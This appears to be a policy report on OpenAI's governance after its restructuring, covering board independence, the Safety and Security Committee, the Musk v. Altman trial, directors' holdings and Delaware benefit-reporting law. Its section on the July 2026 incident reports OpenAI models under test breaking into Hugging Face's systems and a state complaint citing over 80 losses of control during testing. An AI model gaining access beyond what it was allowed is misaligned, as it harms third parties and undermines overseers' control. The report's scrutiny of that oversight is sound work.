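| Topic | What was public in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | OpenAI had not explained how it reads the phrase |
| How and when the Safety and Security Committee has used its authority | Two formal requests for delay, without dates or reasons |
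| Staff, money and technology for the committee | No sign of dedicated staff |
| How the committee learns of safety incidents | Nothing |
| How directors who sit on both boards manage their two sets of duties | Only that they must take yearly training |
| How OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project and assist it | The promise remained in the Charter, without a plan |
| Whether a public share sale would affect the Foundation's control | The Foundation still held its Class N stock; OpenAI had not confirmed what would happen after a sale |
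| How the company decides which directors are independent | The general standard in the agreements, but not how the board applies it |

Some of these questions would be easy to answer. OpenAI could answer the first by publishing a few lines of the contract between the company and the Foundation. The question about resources calls for figures, so that readers can compare one year with the next. Another question is whether the committee reviewed the contract OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026.

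None of the eight topics is compulsory, so OpenAI could meet its obligation with a very different report. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, and quotes Google DeepMind and Anthropic using language much like OpenAI's. Any of them could fill a report with medical discoveries and satisfied users. The advocates' topics are more useful because they concern a feature specific to OpenAI, a charity's control of the company, and how the charity uses that control.

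### Who sits on the two boards

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. OpenAI profiles both banks as customers on its website.

Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, but not the company's. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board. Kolter was already one, and Christiano's appointment met the requirement about seven weeks early. Not For Private Gain's ratings predate the appointment, which would move one commitment from "to be determined" to "compliant" and bring the number rated compliant to six.

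Christiano's appointment changed the balance of the Foundation's board only slightly. At the restructuring, one of its nine directors sat only on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. By October 2026, two of 11 did. The other nine are also company directors, and they can outvote those two on every question, including whether to replace themselves on the company's board.

Christiano's knowledge may matter more than his vote. Not For Private Gain had asked for someone who could help oversee the company as well as give away money, and he fits that description. But the agreements do not require the second director to join the Safety and Security Committee, where such expertise would be most useful.

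The July appointments also made it harder to show that the company's board has an independent majority. Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six sit on both the company's board and the Foundation's. In October 2025, the newsletter Obsolete counted four company directors whose independence could be disputed, so Vélez and Vince would account for the increase.

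Whether this breaks the agreements depends on the definition of independence. If only employees are excluded, the company's board passes easily, because Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but it fails if running one of OpenAI's large customers or business partners also disqualifies a director. The board judges its own members' independence and has not published its reasoning. An attorney general could still argue that it applied the standard unreasonably.

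The Foundation also has few people to help its directors. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the ones it announced work on grants and general operations. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff helps oversee the company. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive.

Some of the Foundation's giving may cover expenses that OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft did too, but they seem to have paid from their business accounts. The cause may be a good one for a charity whose mission is to spread the benefits of AI, but companies also support such programs to improve their reputations.

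### The Safety and Security Committee and the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The agreements give the charity the most authority over safety and security, which includes decisions about how to test a model and when to stop. The incident was therefore a fair test of whether that authority works before something goes wrong.

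OpenAI had several warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own account, staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI made a repair after further trouble on 4 July and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and disclosed it publicly.

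The public record does not show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings, or whether the committee had any say in the decision to resume. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but that leaves open whether the committee was supervising the tests when they went wrong.

The agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and Not For Private Gain rated this commitment "potentially noncompliant" because of the incident. But an accident does not show that directors were considering profit, since a board that ignored profit could still misjudge a risk. The rule is also addressed to directors, and the advocates themselves say that employees made many of the decisions that led to the incident.

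Delaware law can also hold directors responsible if they consciously ignore signs of serious trouble, but a plaintiff would have to show that the warnings reached them. If the committee knew in June and did nothing, its members would find that hard to defend. If nobody told them, the more likely failing is that the charity had no reliable way of finding out.

Two months before the incident, a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argues that this conflicts with what OpenAI promised the attorneys general. Taylor may only have meant that the company does the daily work, which is true and closer to what the lawyer had asked. But he didn't mention the one body at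 the charity that can halt a model's release.

OpenAI's written safety policy also does not match the agreements. The Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. OpenAI said it would review the document at least once a year. By September 2026, the framework still did not mention that the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the charity or that the committee can require safety measures.

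OpenAI was also supposed to add new safeguards to the framework before any model reached the framework's highest level of risk. In August 2026 the company said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. It paused part of Astra's training and testing and promised to update the framework, but it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain's account attributes these decisions to the company and does not mention the committee.

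OpenAI wrote a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Under SB 53, OpenAI can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking this framework, but not for breaking the older policy. However, the framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has made available outside the company, and the July incident involved models still being tested. It also lacks the older policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the highest level of risk.

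### What the attorneys general learned, and when

Bonta told Politico in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He may have meant that OpenAI informed him before it told the public on 21 July, or only that his staff began asking questions once the news broke. The memorandum requires regular meetings but no report when something goes wrong, so it does not show which he meant. The content of Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings's own meetings with OpenAI is also private.

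Other states used their consumer protection laws. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI and told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the intrusion, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, five weeks before California announced one. Alabama has no agreement with OpenAI and no special authority over the charity.

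| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 3 August | Fifteen states write to OpenAI |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the incident |
| Early September | Bonta's investigation becomes public |
| 16 September | News reports cover further safety incidents that OpenAI has disclosed |
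| 30 September | Bonta's office announces a subpoena |
| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | Bonta sues OpenAI |

The most informative document for outsiders was the technical report that OpenAI voluntarily published on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research released their own short investigation the same day. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) had reported that OpenAI would share such a report with the relevant authorities and publish its findings. Journalists at Reuters and Politico had already uncovered parts of the story.

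Bonta's office later learned that the problem was much wider. The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta said in a statement that these cases involved "access to third-party networks and websites" (Slashdot, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control*, 2026).

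By then the memorandum had been in force for a year, long enough for about four quarterly meetings between OpenAI's senior staff and Bonta's office. If OpenAI had described these incidents at the meetings, Bonta would have had little reason to present the number as a recent admission. OpenAI may not have known the number earlier, since the company and others found some of the cases only after July. In that case, Bonta's office could not have learned it from the meetings, because OpenAI can only report what it has noticed.

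### California's lawsuit

Bonta's investigation led to a lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state is seeking civil penalties and a court order against such testing.

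The state's case depends on the difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A mismatch like this is easier to prove than a breach of the memorandum's rule on safety decisions, which would require Bonta to show what directors were thinking. OpenAI's blog posts may therefore expose it to penalties more than the promises it negotiated with Bonta's office. Other AI companies may respond to the case by saying less about their safety practices.

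The suit names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, and the complaint refers to them together as "OpenAI". Including the Foundation could be useful, because a court order would then bind the body that appoints the company's directors. But treating the two as one organisation also fits the critics' view that the charity has not acted as a separate check on the business.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the big AI developers have found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. There is some truth in his complaint, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this but considers OpenAI's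 incident the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact, partly because OpenAI had noticed the problem early and failed to fix it properly.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that outside organisations would examine its safeguards from within the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate how well OpenAI's models behave and how well the company monitors them. The protocols cover on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If the assessors can publish freely, the public may learn more from them than from the agreements. But OpenAI set up this pilot itself, and the agreements don't require the company to continue it.

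The outcome in California will also depend on whether the state has enough technical staff to judge what OpenAI tells it. In February 2026 Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was already investigating Elon Musk's xAI over sexualised images. The memorandum provides for hiring experts at the Foundation's expense to review proposals such as a change of control, but not to investigate accidents.

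### The OpenAI Report Card

In October 2026 an advocacy page called the *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI's first year under the California memorandum. The publisher is almost certainly EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups that wants the charity's assets under independent control. The *Report Card* refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its publisher's own, and EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced such a letter on 6 May.

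The page describes the boards accurately and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its claim that OpenAI appointed Christiano "at the last minute" is less fair, because seven weeks of the year remained. The page also suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image after the July incident. That is possible, but OpenAI may also have appointed him then because it needed safety expertise.

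Several of the page's claims about safety go further than the evidence. It says that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission". OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from its tax return, as Gioino reported, but the memorandum concerns the mission in the charity's charter, and the attorneys general say that mission did not change. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on this point.

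The page also says that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety groups since the restructuring. But its longer account puts the closures over roughly two years, so some must have come before the restructuring in October 2025. Losing those teams may well have made OpenAI less safe, but it did not in itself break the agreement, because none of the 20 commitments requires OpenAI to keep a particular team.

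Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs for the Safety and Security Committee. The page's most consequential mistake is to say that the Foundation itself must staff and resource the committee properly. The company would break the agreement if it refused a request for safety experts, but if the Foundation never asked for any, the company could say that it had complied. In that case, the attorneys general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected their own duties, which is harder and depends on general charity law.

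The authors also write that the agreement and the law require OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. This is true of the Foundation's directors, but the company's directors must disregard profit only in decisions about safety and security.

In its May letter, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition made a potentially more serious accusation. Orson Aguilar, one of its members, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" when it sought Bonta's approval. If so, Bonta may have grounds to challenge the deal, but he would need proof that OpenAI knew an important fact in October 2025 and withheld it. The coalition believes that some of this proof emerged in the Musk v. Altman trial.

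## What the Musk v. Altman trial disclosed

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. By then OpenAI's leaders had testified for three weeks in federal court. They disclosed how often the charity's safety committee had asked for a model to be delayed, what two co-founders' shares were worth and how much Sam Altman had invested in OpenAI's business partners. Journalists had already reported some of Altman's investments, but none of these facts came from the charity's tax returns or its agreements with the attorneys general.

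### The lawsuit and its outcome

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of taking his money for a charity and using it to build a business. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he claimed that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. In November 2024 he added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. The defendants also included California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains that Musk had asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff and had received no answer.

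Musk asked for an order to stop the restructuring while the case continued and to bar OpenAI from doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). But she agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered an early trial on that claim in the autumn of 2025. The trial began in late April 2026.

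Musk's right to sue also depended on whether his gifts had created a trust. Donors normally have no standing to sue over money they have already given. If there was a trust, however, Musk could ask the court to enforce its terms, as Fortune (2025) explained. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

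OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because he had given through intermediaries. According to the court's January 2026 order, which FindLaw publishes, Musk first gave to YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which owned the money once he had paid it in. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that giving this way did not deprive him of standing.

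OpenAI's tax returns don't name donors, but the order also shows that Musk gave $38 million, more than a quarter of the roughly $138 million in contributions the charity reported up to 2024. The part he gave through donor-advised funds could generally count as public support, even though it came from one billionaire.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. OpenAI had argued that the alleged harm occurred before the cut-off dates for the three counts, which The American Bazaar lists as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two dates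 are three and two years before Musk's original complaint, and the third is three years before the amended complaint that added Microsoft.

The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. So no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke a promise to him. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Searches in early December 2026 found no report that he had filed one.

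### Kolter and Taylor on the charity's role

Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. He testified on 12 May that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). He said it had asked many other times for information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back.

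This is the best public evidence that the charity uses its most important power, but the quoted testimony does not identify the models or give the reasons, the dates or the length of the delays. The dates matter because the committee has existed since May 2024 but gained its contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions only with the restructuring in October 2025. If both requests came before the restructuring, they are not evidence of how well the contract works. The phrase "sort of formally" is also odd, because one would expect a committee with a contractual right to have a set procedure.

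OpenAI did not have to put any of this in a public document. A charity chooses which achievements to describe on Form 990, and the company's annual mission report has no required topics. Bonta's office may have heard about the requests at its regular meetings with OpenAI, but those meetings are private.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization". Readers of the charity's tax returns could have inferred much of this from how little it spent on anything but grants.

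But in the 2024 return, OpenAI also claimed the company's research as one of the charity's achievements. Altman signed the return six months before Taylor testified.

### Financial interests in OpenAI and its partners

On 12 May Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025 (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*, 2026). Brockman had testified a week earlier that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, valued his at about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026).

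| Person | Holding | Value | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Helion Energy, a fusion power company | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future energy supply |
| Sam Altman | Stripe, a financial software company | $633 million | Business deal, no details given |
| Sam Altman | Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing drug company | $258 million | Business deal, no details given |
| Sam Altman | Cerebras, a chip maker | $3.2 million | Computing deal worth at least $10 billion |
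| Sam Altman | Reddit | More than $600 million when it listed in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Content partnership, May 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI | Almost $30 billion | President and co-founder |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | About $7 billion | Former chief scientist and co-founder |

The other four companies on Altman's list were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he had never put his own money into the company, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). He owns stakes in two start-ups Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman. These holdings give him a financial reason to want Altman's other investments to do well.

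Helion is the most serious case. The company has no revenue. At the $5.4 billion valuation set by private investors, Altman's stake would be about 31% of the company. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. Shivon Zilis, a director until March 2023, called the proposal "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Zilis has children with Musk and joined him as a plaintiff in 2024, so she is not a neutral witness.

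The Wall Street Journal, not the trial, revealed the largest proposed deal with Helion. It reported in April 2026 that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. At that valuation, Altman's existing stake would have been worth about $11 billion on paper, before allowing for any new shares.

The Cerebras deal is weaker evidence against Altman, because his stake is small by his standards. It may matter more for Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo, who also own shares in Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The *Report Card* does not give the amounts. It puts the contract at $20 billion, twice Reuters' figure, and dates it to about two months after the California memorandum.

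The trial disclosed less about the other directors. Not For Private Gain lists their business ties, most of which were publicly available without a lawsuit. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. None of these entries gives the value of the director's own interest.

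### Why the filings did not show these interests

Schedule L of Form 990 covers only a charity's own dealings with insiders, and Helion, Reddit and Cerebras dealt with OpenAI's business, not the charity. Even if the charity had signed the Helion agreement, it might not have had to report it, because a company counts as an insider's own only if insiders together control more than 35% of it. Altman's share appears to be slightly below that.

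The form also does little to show how much an insider's shares have gained in value. OpenAI's 2024 return valued the profit interests at zero, but Brockman's testimony gives an idea of how much they can be worth.

Filers must also disclose business relationships between their directors, officers and key employees. But investing in the same company generally counts as a business relationship only if each person owns more than 10% of the company or helps to run it. Brockman could therefore have a large sum at stake in Altman's investments without this rule requiring disclosure.

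The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors, but they do not require it to publish what its directors own. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could have demanded a list of holdings during their review, but if they did, they did not publish it.

The trial also made public private messages, which routine filings don't contain. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition drew Bonta's attention to texts between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. The coalition believes the texts raise the question of whether Microsoft hand-picked OpenAI's board. On its tax return, the charity reports only the formal rule that the board elects its own members.

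Securities law would have required more disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public must describe recent deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share sale in June 2026. If the sale goes ahead, investors should learn about such deals without a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's defence

Altman's main answer was that he had stayed out of the decisions. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. In March 2026 he left Helion's board as the companies explored a larger deal. Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks with Reddit. Altman replied that other people had been in the room and the board was to approve any final terms.

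Taylor told the court that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*). Even Zilis's testimony supports OpenAI on one point, since she said that the board knew about Altman's and Brockman's interests in Helion and that neither of them voted on the proposal.

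This is a reasonable defence in company law, where it is usually enough that directors with no stake in a deal approve it knowing all the important facts. It is a weaker answer to concerns about influence because, by his own account, Altman suggested Helion to the board and recommended it before he stepped aside. Recusal also works only if the remaining directors are willing to say no to their chief executive, and outsiders can't read the minutes to see whether they ever did.

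### The inquiries by Congress and ten attorneys general

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' conflicts of interest, and for all of OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015. OpenAI had until 22 May to respond. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so it did not compel OpenAI to hand anything over.

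Comer said he was concerned that companies might use charitable donations to inflate the value of firms in which their executives own shares. This does not fit the Helion proposal very well. The charity had total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024, so a $500 million investment would have had to come from the business. But the charity could still have lost money, because with 26% of the company, it would bear about 26 cents of every dollar that OpenAI overpaid.

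On 12 May ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's documents closely before any share sale. They represented Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and argued that his interests have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's results because he holds no direct equity in it. They also asked about his brief dismissal in 2023 and warned that state pension funds could suffer if OpenAI went public without better controls.

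The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise OpenAI's charity, did not sign the letter. The SEC declined to comment. Wegmann and colleagues report that the agency has brought fewer cases against Wall Street under its current chairman, Paul Atkins.

The trial only partly prompted these inquiries. Both letters rely on The Wall Street Journal's April article, although Comer also cites Brockman's testimony. Politics may also have played a part. Comer had supported Musk's work on cutting government spending, and Musk's critics say he and other rivals of OpenAI are trying to turn regulators against the company. The questions are still reasonable, because Altman's holdings are real and OpenAI had not published them.

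### The limits of lawsuits as a source of information

Few people could have brought this case. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars, could pay for years of litigation and owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. OpenAI argued that the suit's real purpose was to harm a rival of Musk's company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The court never decided whether his gifts had created a trust, so another donor would have to argue standing again.

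The public was also lucky that the case went to trial. Gonzalez Rogers said after the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". If she had ruled before the trial that Musk was too late, none of the witnesses would have testified in open court. But the early verdict prevented a second phase, in which she would have decided on remedies. Musk sought up to $134 billion from the defendants, according to ABC7 News, so that phase might have produced evidence about what the charity had given up in the restructuring.

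The trial made information public later than tax returns typically do. OpenAI's 2024 return appeared less than two years after the earliest events it covered. The public heard Altman's account of his approach to the board about Helion roughly three and a half years after the approach itself, and his account of the Reddit talks two years after the deal.

Each side also asked questions that suited its case. Molo needed evidence that Altman had enriched himself, so he examined Altman's investments in detail. Kolter's testimony helped OpenAI because it suggested that the charity still had real power over the business. Neither side had much to gain from establishing which models the committee had delayed, or why.

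Also, no one has to keep trial evidence up to date. OpenAI has no duty to publish a new list of Altman's holdings each year or to report further delays the committee requests. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems two months after the verdict, the public again could not find out what the committee had known.

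## Delaware's reporting rule for public benefit corporations

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to report on its public benefit at least every two years, whereas the evidence in the Musk trial came out once, and largely by luck. But a PBC only has to report to its stockholders, and its own board decides how to measure success. Anthropic published a report on its public benefit in 2026. OpenAI Group's first statement under the Delaware law is probably not due until October 2027.

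### What the law requires

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, a PBC should operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner", and its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good cause qualifies, because the definition covers any positive effect, or reduction in a negative one, on people or interests other than the company's stockholders. An outsider could check a company's promise to support a local theatre by counting performances, but there is no agreed way to measure Anthropic's purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity.

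Section 365 contains the directors' duty to balance the public benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Section 367 limits who can sue over that balance. The reporting rule is in section 366, under which every benefit statement must include:

1. the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people the company materially affects;
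2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, it can pick goals it expects to meet. An AI developer's board could make helping scientists an objective, measure it by the number of researchers with free accounts, and truthfully report success every time.

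Such a narrow report is harder to defend because the statement must also cover the people the company materially affects. For an AI developer, these could include workers who lose their jobs, writers whose books it used in training, and businesses whose systems its models attack. But the law does not say who counts as materially affected, and the board sets the objectives for this part of the statement too.

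A PBC does not have to publish its statement or file it with the state. It can use its own measures instead of an outside organisation's, and nobody has to audit the result. Section 366 lets a company write stricter terms into its charter or bylaws, such as more frequent statements, publication or third-party certification. Otherwise, the only regular notice the law requires is a line in each invitation to a stockholders' meeting saying the company is a PBC.

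PBCs can interpret the rule loosely, according to Cooley GO, a law firm's online guide for young companies. Some send stockholders a formal notice, while others send a letter from the chief executive or slides. Early-stage companies tend to do the minimum, while many mature ones include the statement in a public report on their social impact. The guide warns against reporting only good news, because a misleading statement can create legal liability even if only stockholders receive it.

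### Public reports in other states

Most other states that allow this kind of company call it a benefit corporation and follow a model law backed by B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies. Thirty states and the District of Columbia allowed some version of it by October 2015, according to *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015). The model law is stricter than Delaware's law on nearly every point. The table also includes the annual report that OpenAI promised California's attorney general.

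| | Delaware law | Model law | OpenAI's California memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every two years | Every year | At least every year |
| Who receives it | Stockholders | Stockholders, and the public through the company's website | The public |
| Filing with the state | Not required | Required, but most states left this out | Not required |
| Outside standard | Optional | Required | Not required |
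| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Contents | Objectives, standards, facts and an assessment | What the company did for the public, what hindered it, how it performed against the standard, and what it paid its directors | Progress toward the mission |

Unlike the model law, Delaware's law does not require a company to explain what hindered it. A representative of B Lab told Murray that Delaware's rule was weaker than the group wanted, because reports were less frequent and companies did not have to post or file them.

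A few states also have specific penalties for not reporting. In Minnesota, a company that fails to file its annual report loses its status as a public benefit corporation. Nevada expressly allows lawsuits over missing reports, but only by certain people, such as stockholders and directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, which requires annual public reports from its own benefit corporations, but Delaware's rule applies to the two companies because they are incorporated there.

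OpenAI Group's agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish a report every year. Under Delaware's PBC statute alone, it could report every second year and send the statement only to its stockholders.

If a report never appears, California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum but has no role under section 366. Stockholders, who are not parties to the memorandum, can rely on section 366. OpenAI could meet both duties with one document if it sent the document to stockholders and included all four parts of a benefit statement.

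OpenAI Group is not late in delivering the statement the statute requires. In Cooley GO's example, a company that became a PBC on 1 March 2025 must deliver its first statement by 1 March 2027. If OpenAI Group's two years began with the restructuring on 28 October 2025, it has until 28 October 2027.

### How the law protects directors

If Anthropic's directors cut short a safety test to release a model before a rival did, and the model then caused serious harm, the victims could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Under section 365(b), a PBC's directors owe no duty to people simply because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The victims might have other claims, such as one over a defective product, but they would have those against any company.

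A stockholder with enough shares could sue over the decision but would probably lose. The law treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who had read the test results and discussed the risks would probably meet this standard even if most safety researchers thought they had chosen badly. A judge would not decide whether a longer test would have served humanity better.

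Owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. This rule is practical because most start-up directors own shares, but it lets directors enrich themselves by favouring profit over the mission and still count as disinterested.

Section 365(c) also limits what a successful plaintiff can win. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director's failure to balance competing interests properly counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, as long as the director had no conflict of interest and the charter does not provide otherwise. The plaintiff might therefore get a court order against the company's plan but no money from the directors who approved it.

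A board that never considered the public benefit would be in a weaker position, because the law requires it to weigh all three interests. But a board can easily create a record of having weighed them, and a few lines in the minutes of each meeting may be enough.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

To sue over the balancing duty, stockholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a company as large as Anthropic, $2 million would be far less than 2%.

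Before Anthropic's shares were listed in November 2026, only the 2% rule applied. The investment site inter.capital, in its coverage of the share sale, gives a valuation of $965 billion. At that valuation, 2% was about $19.3 billion, which only the largest holders could have met alone. An employee with $10 million in shares would have needed nearly 2,000 colleagues with holdings of the same size to reach 2%.

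Going public has given far more people the right to sue over Anthropic's public benefit, because stockholders now need only $2 million of stock to bring a case. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, or roughly one 480,000th of the company at the earlier valuation. Stockholders can pool their shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together. A wealthy campaigner or a small pension fund could sue alone.

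A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must also generally have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 could not challenge a choice from that summer. The stockholder must first ask the board to act or explain why asking would be pointless. Any damages go to the company, so stockholders have little financial reason to sue.

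Investors who want less focus on the mission can use the same rule. A hedge fund with $2 million in shares could argue that Anthropic's board gave too little weight to profit when it delayed a model. Such investors may well be more likely to sue, because they can point to a loss in dollars.

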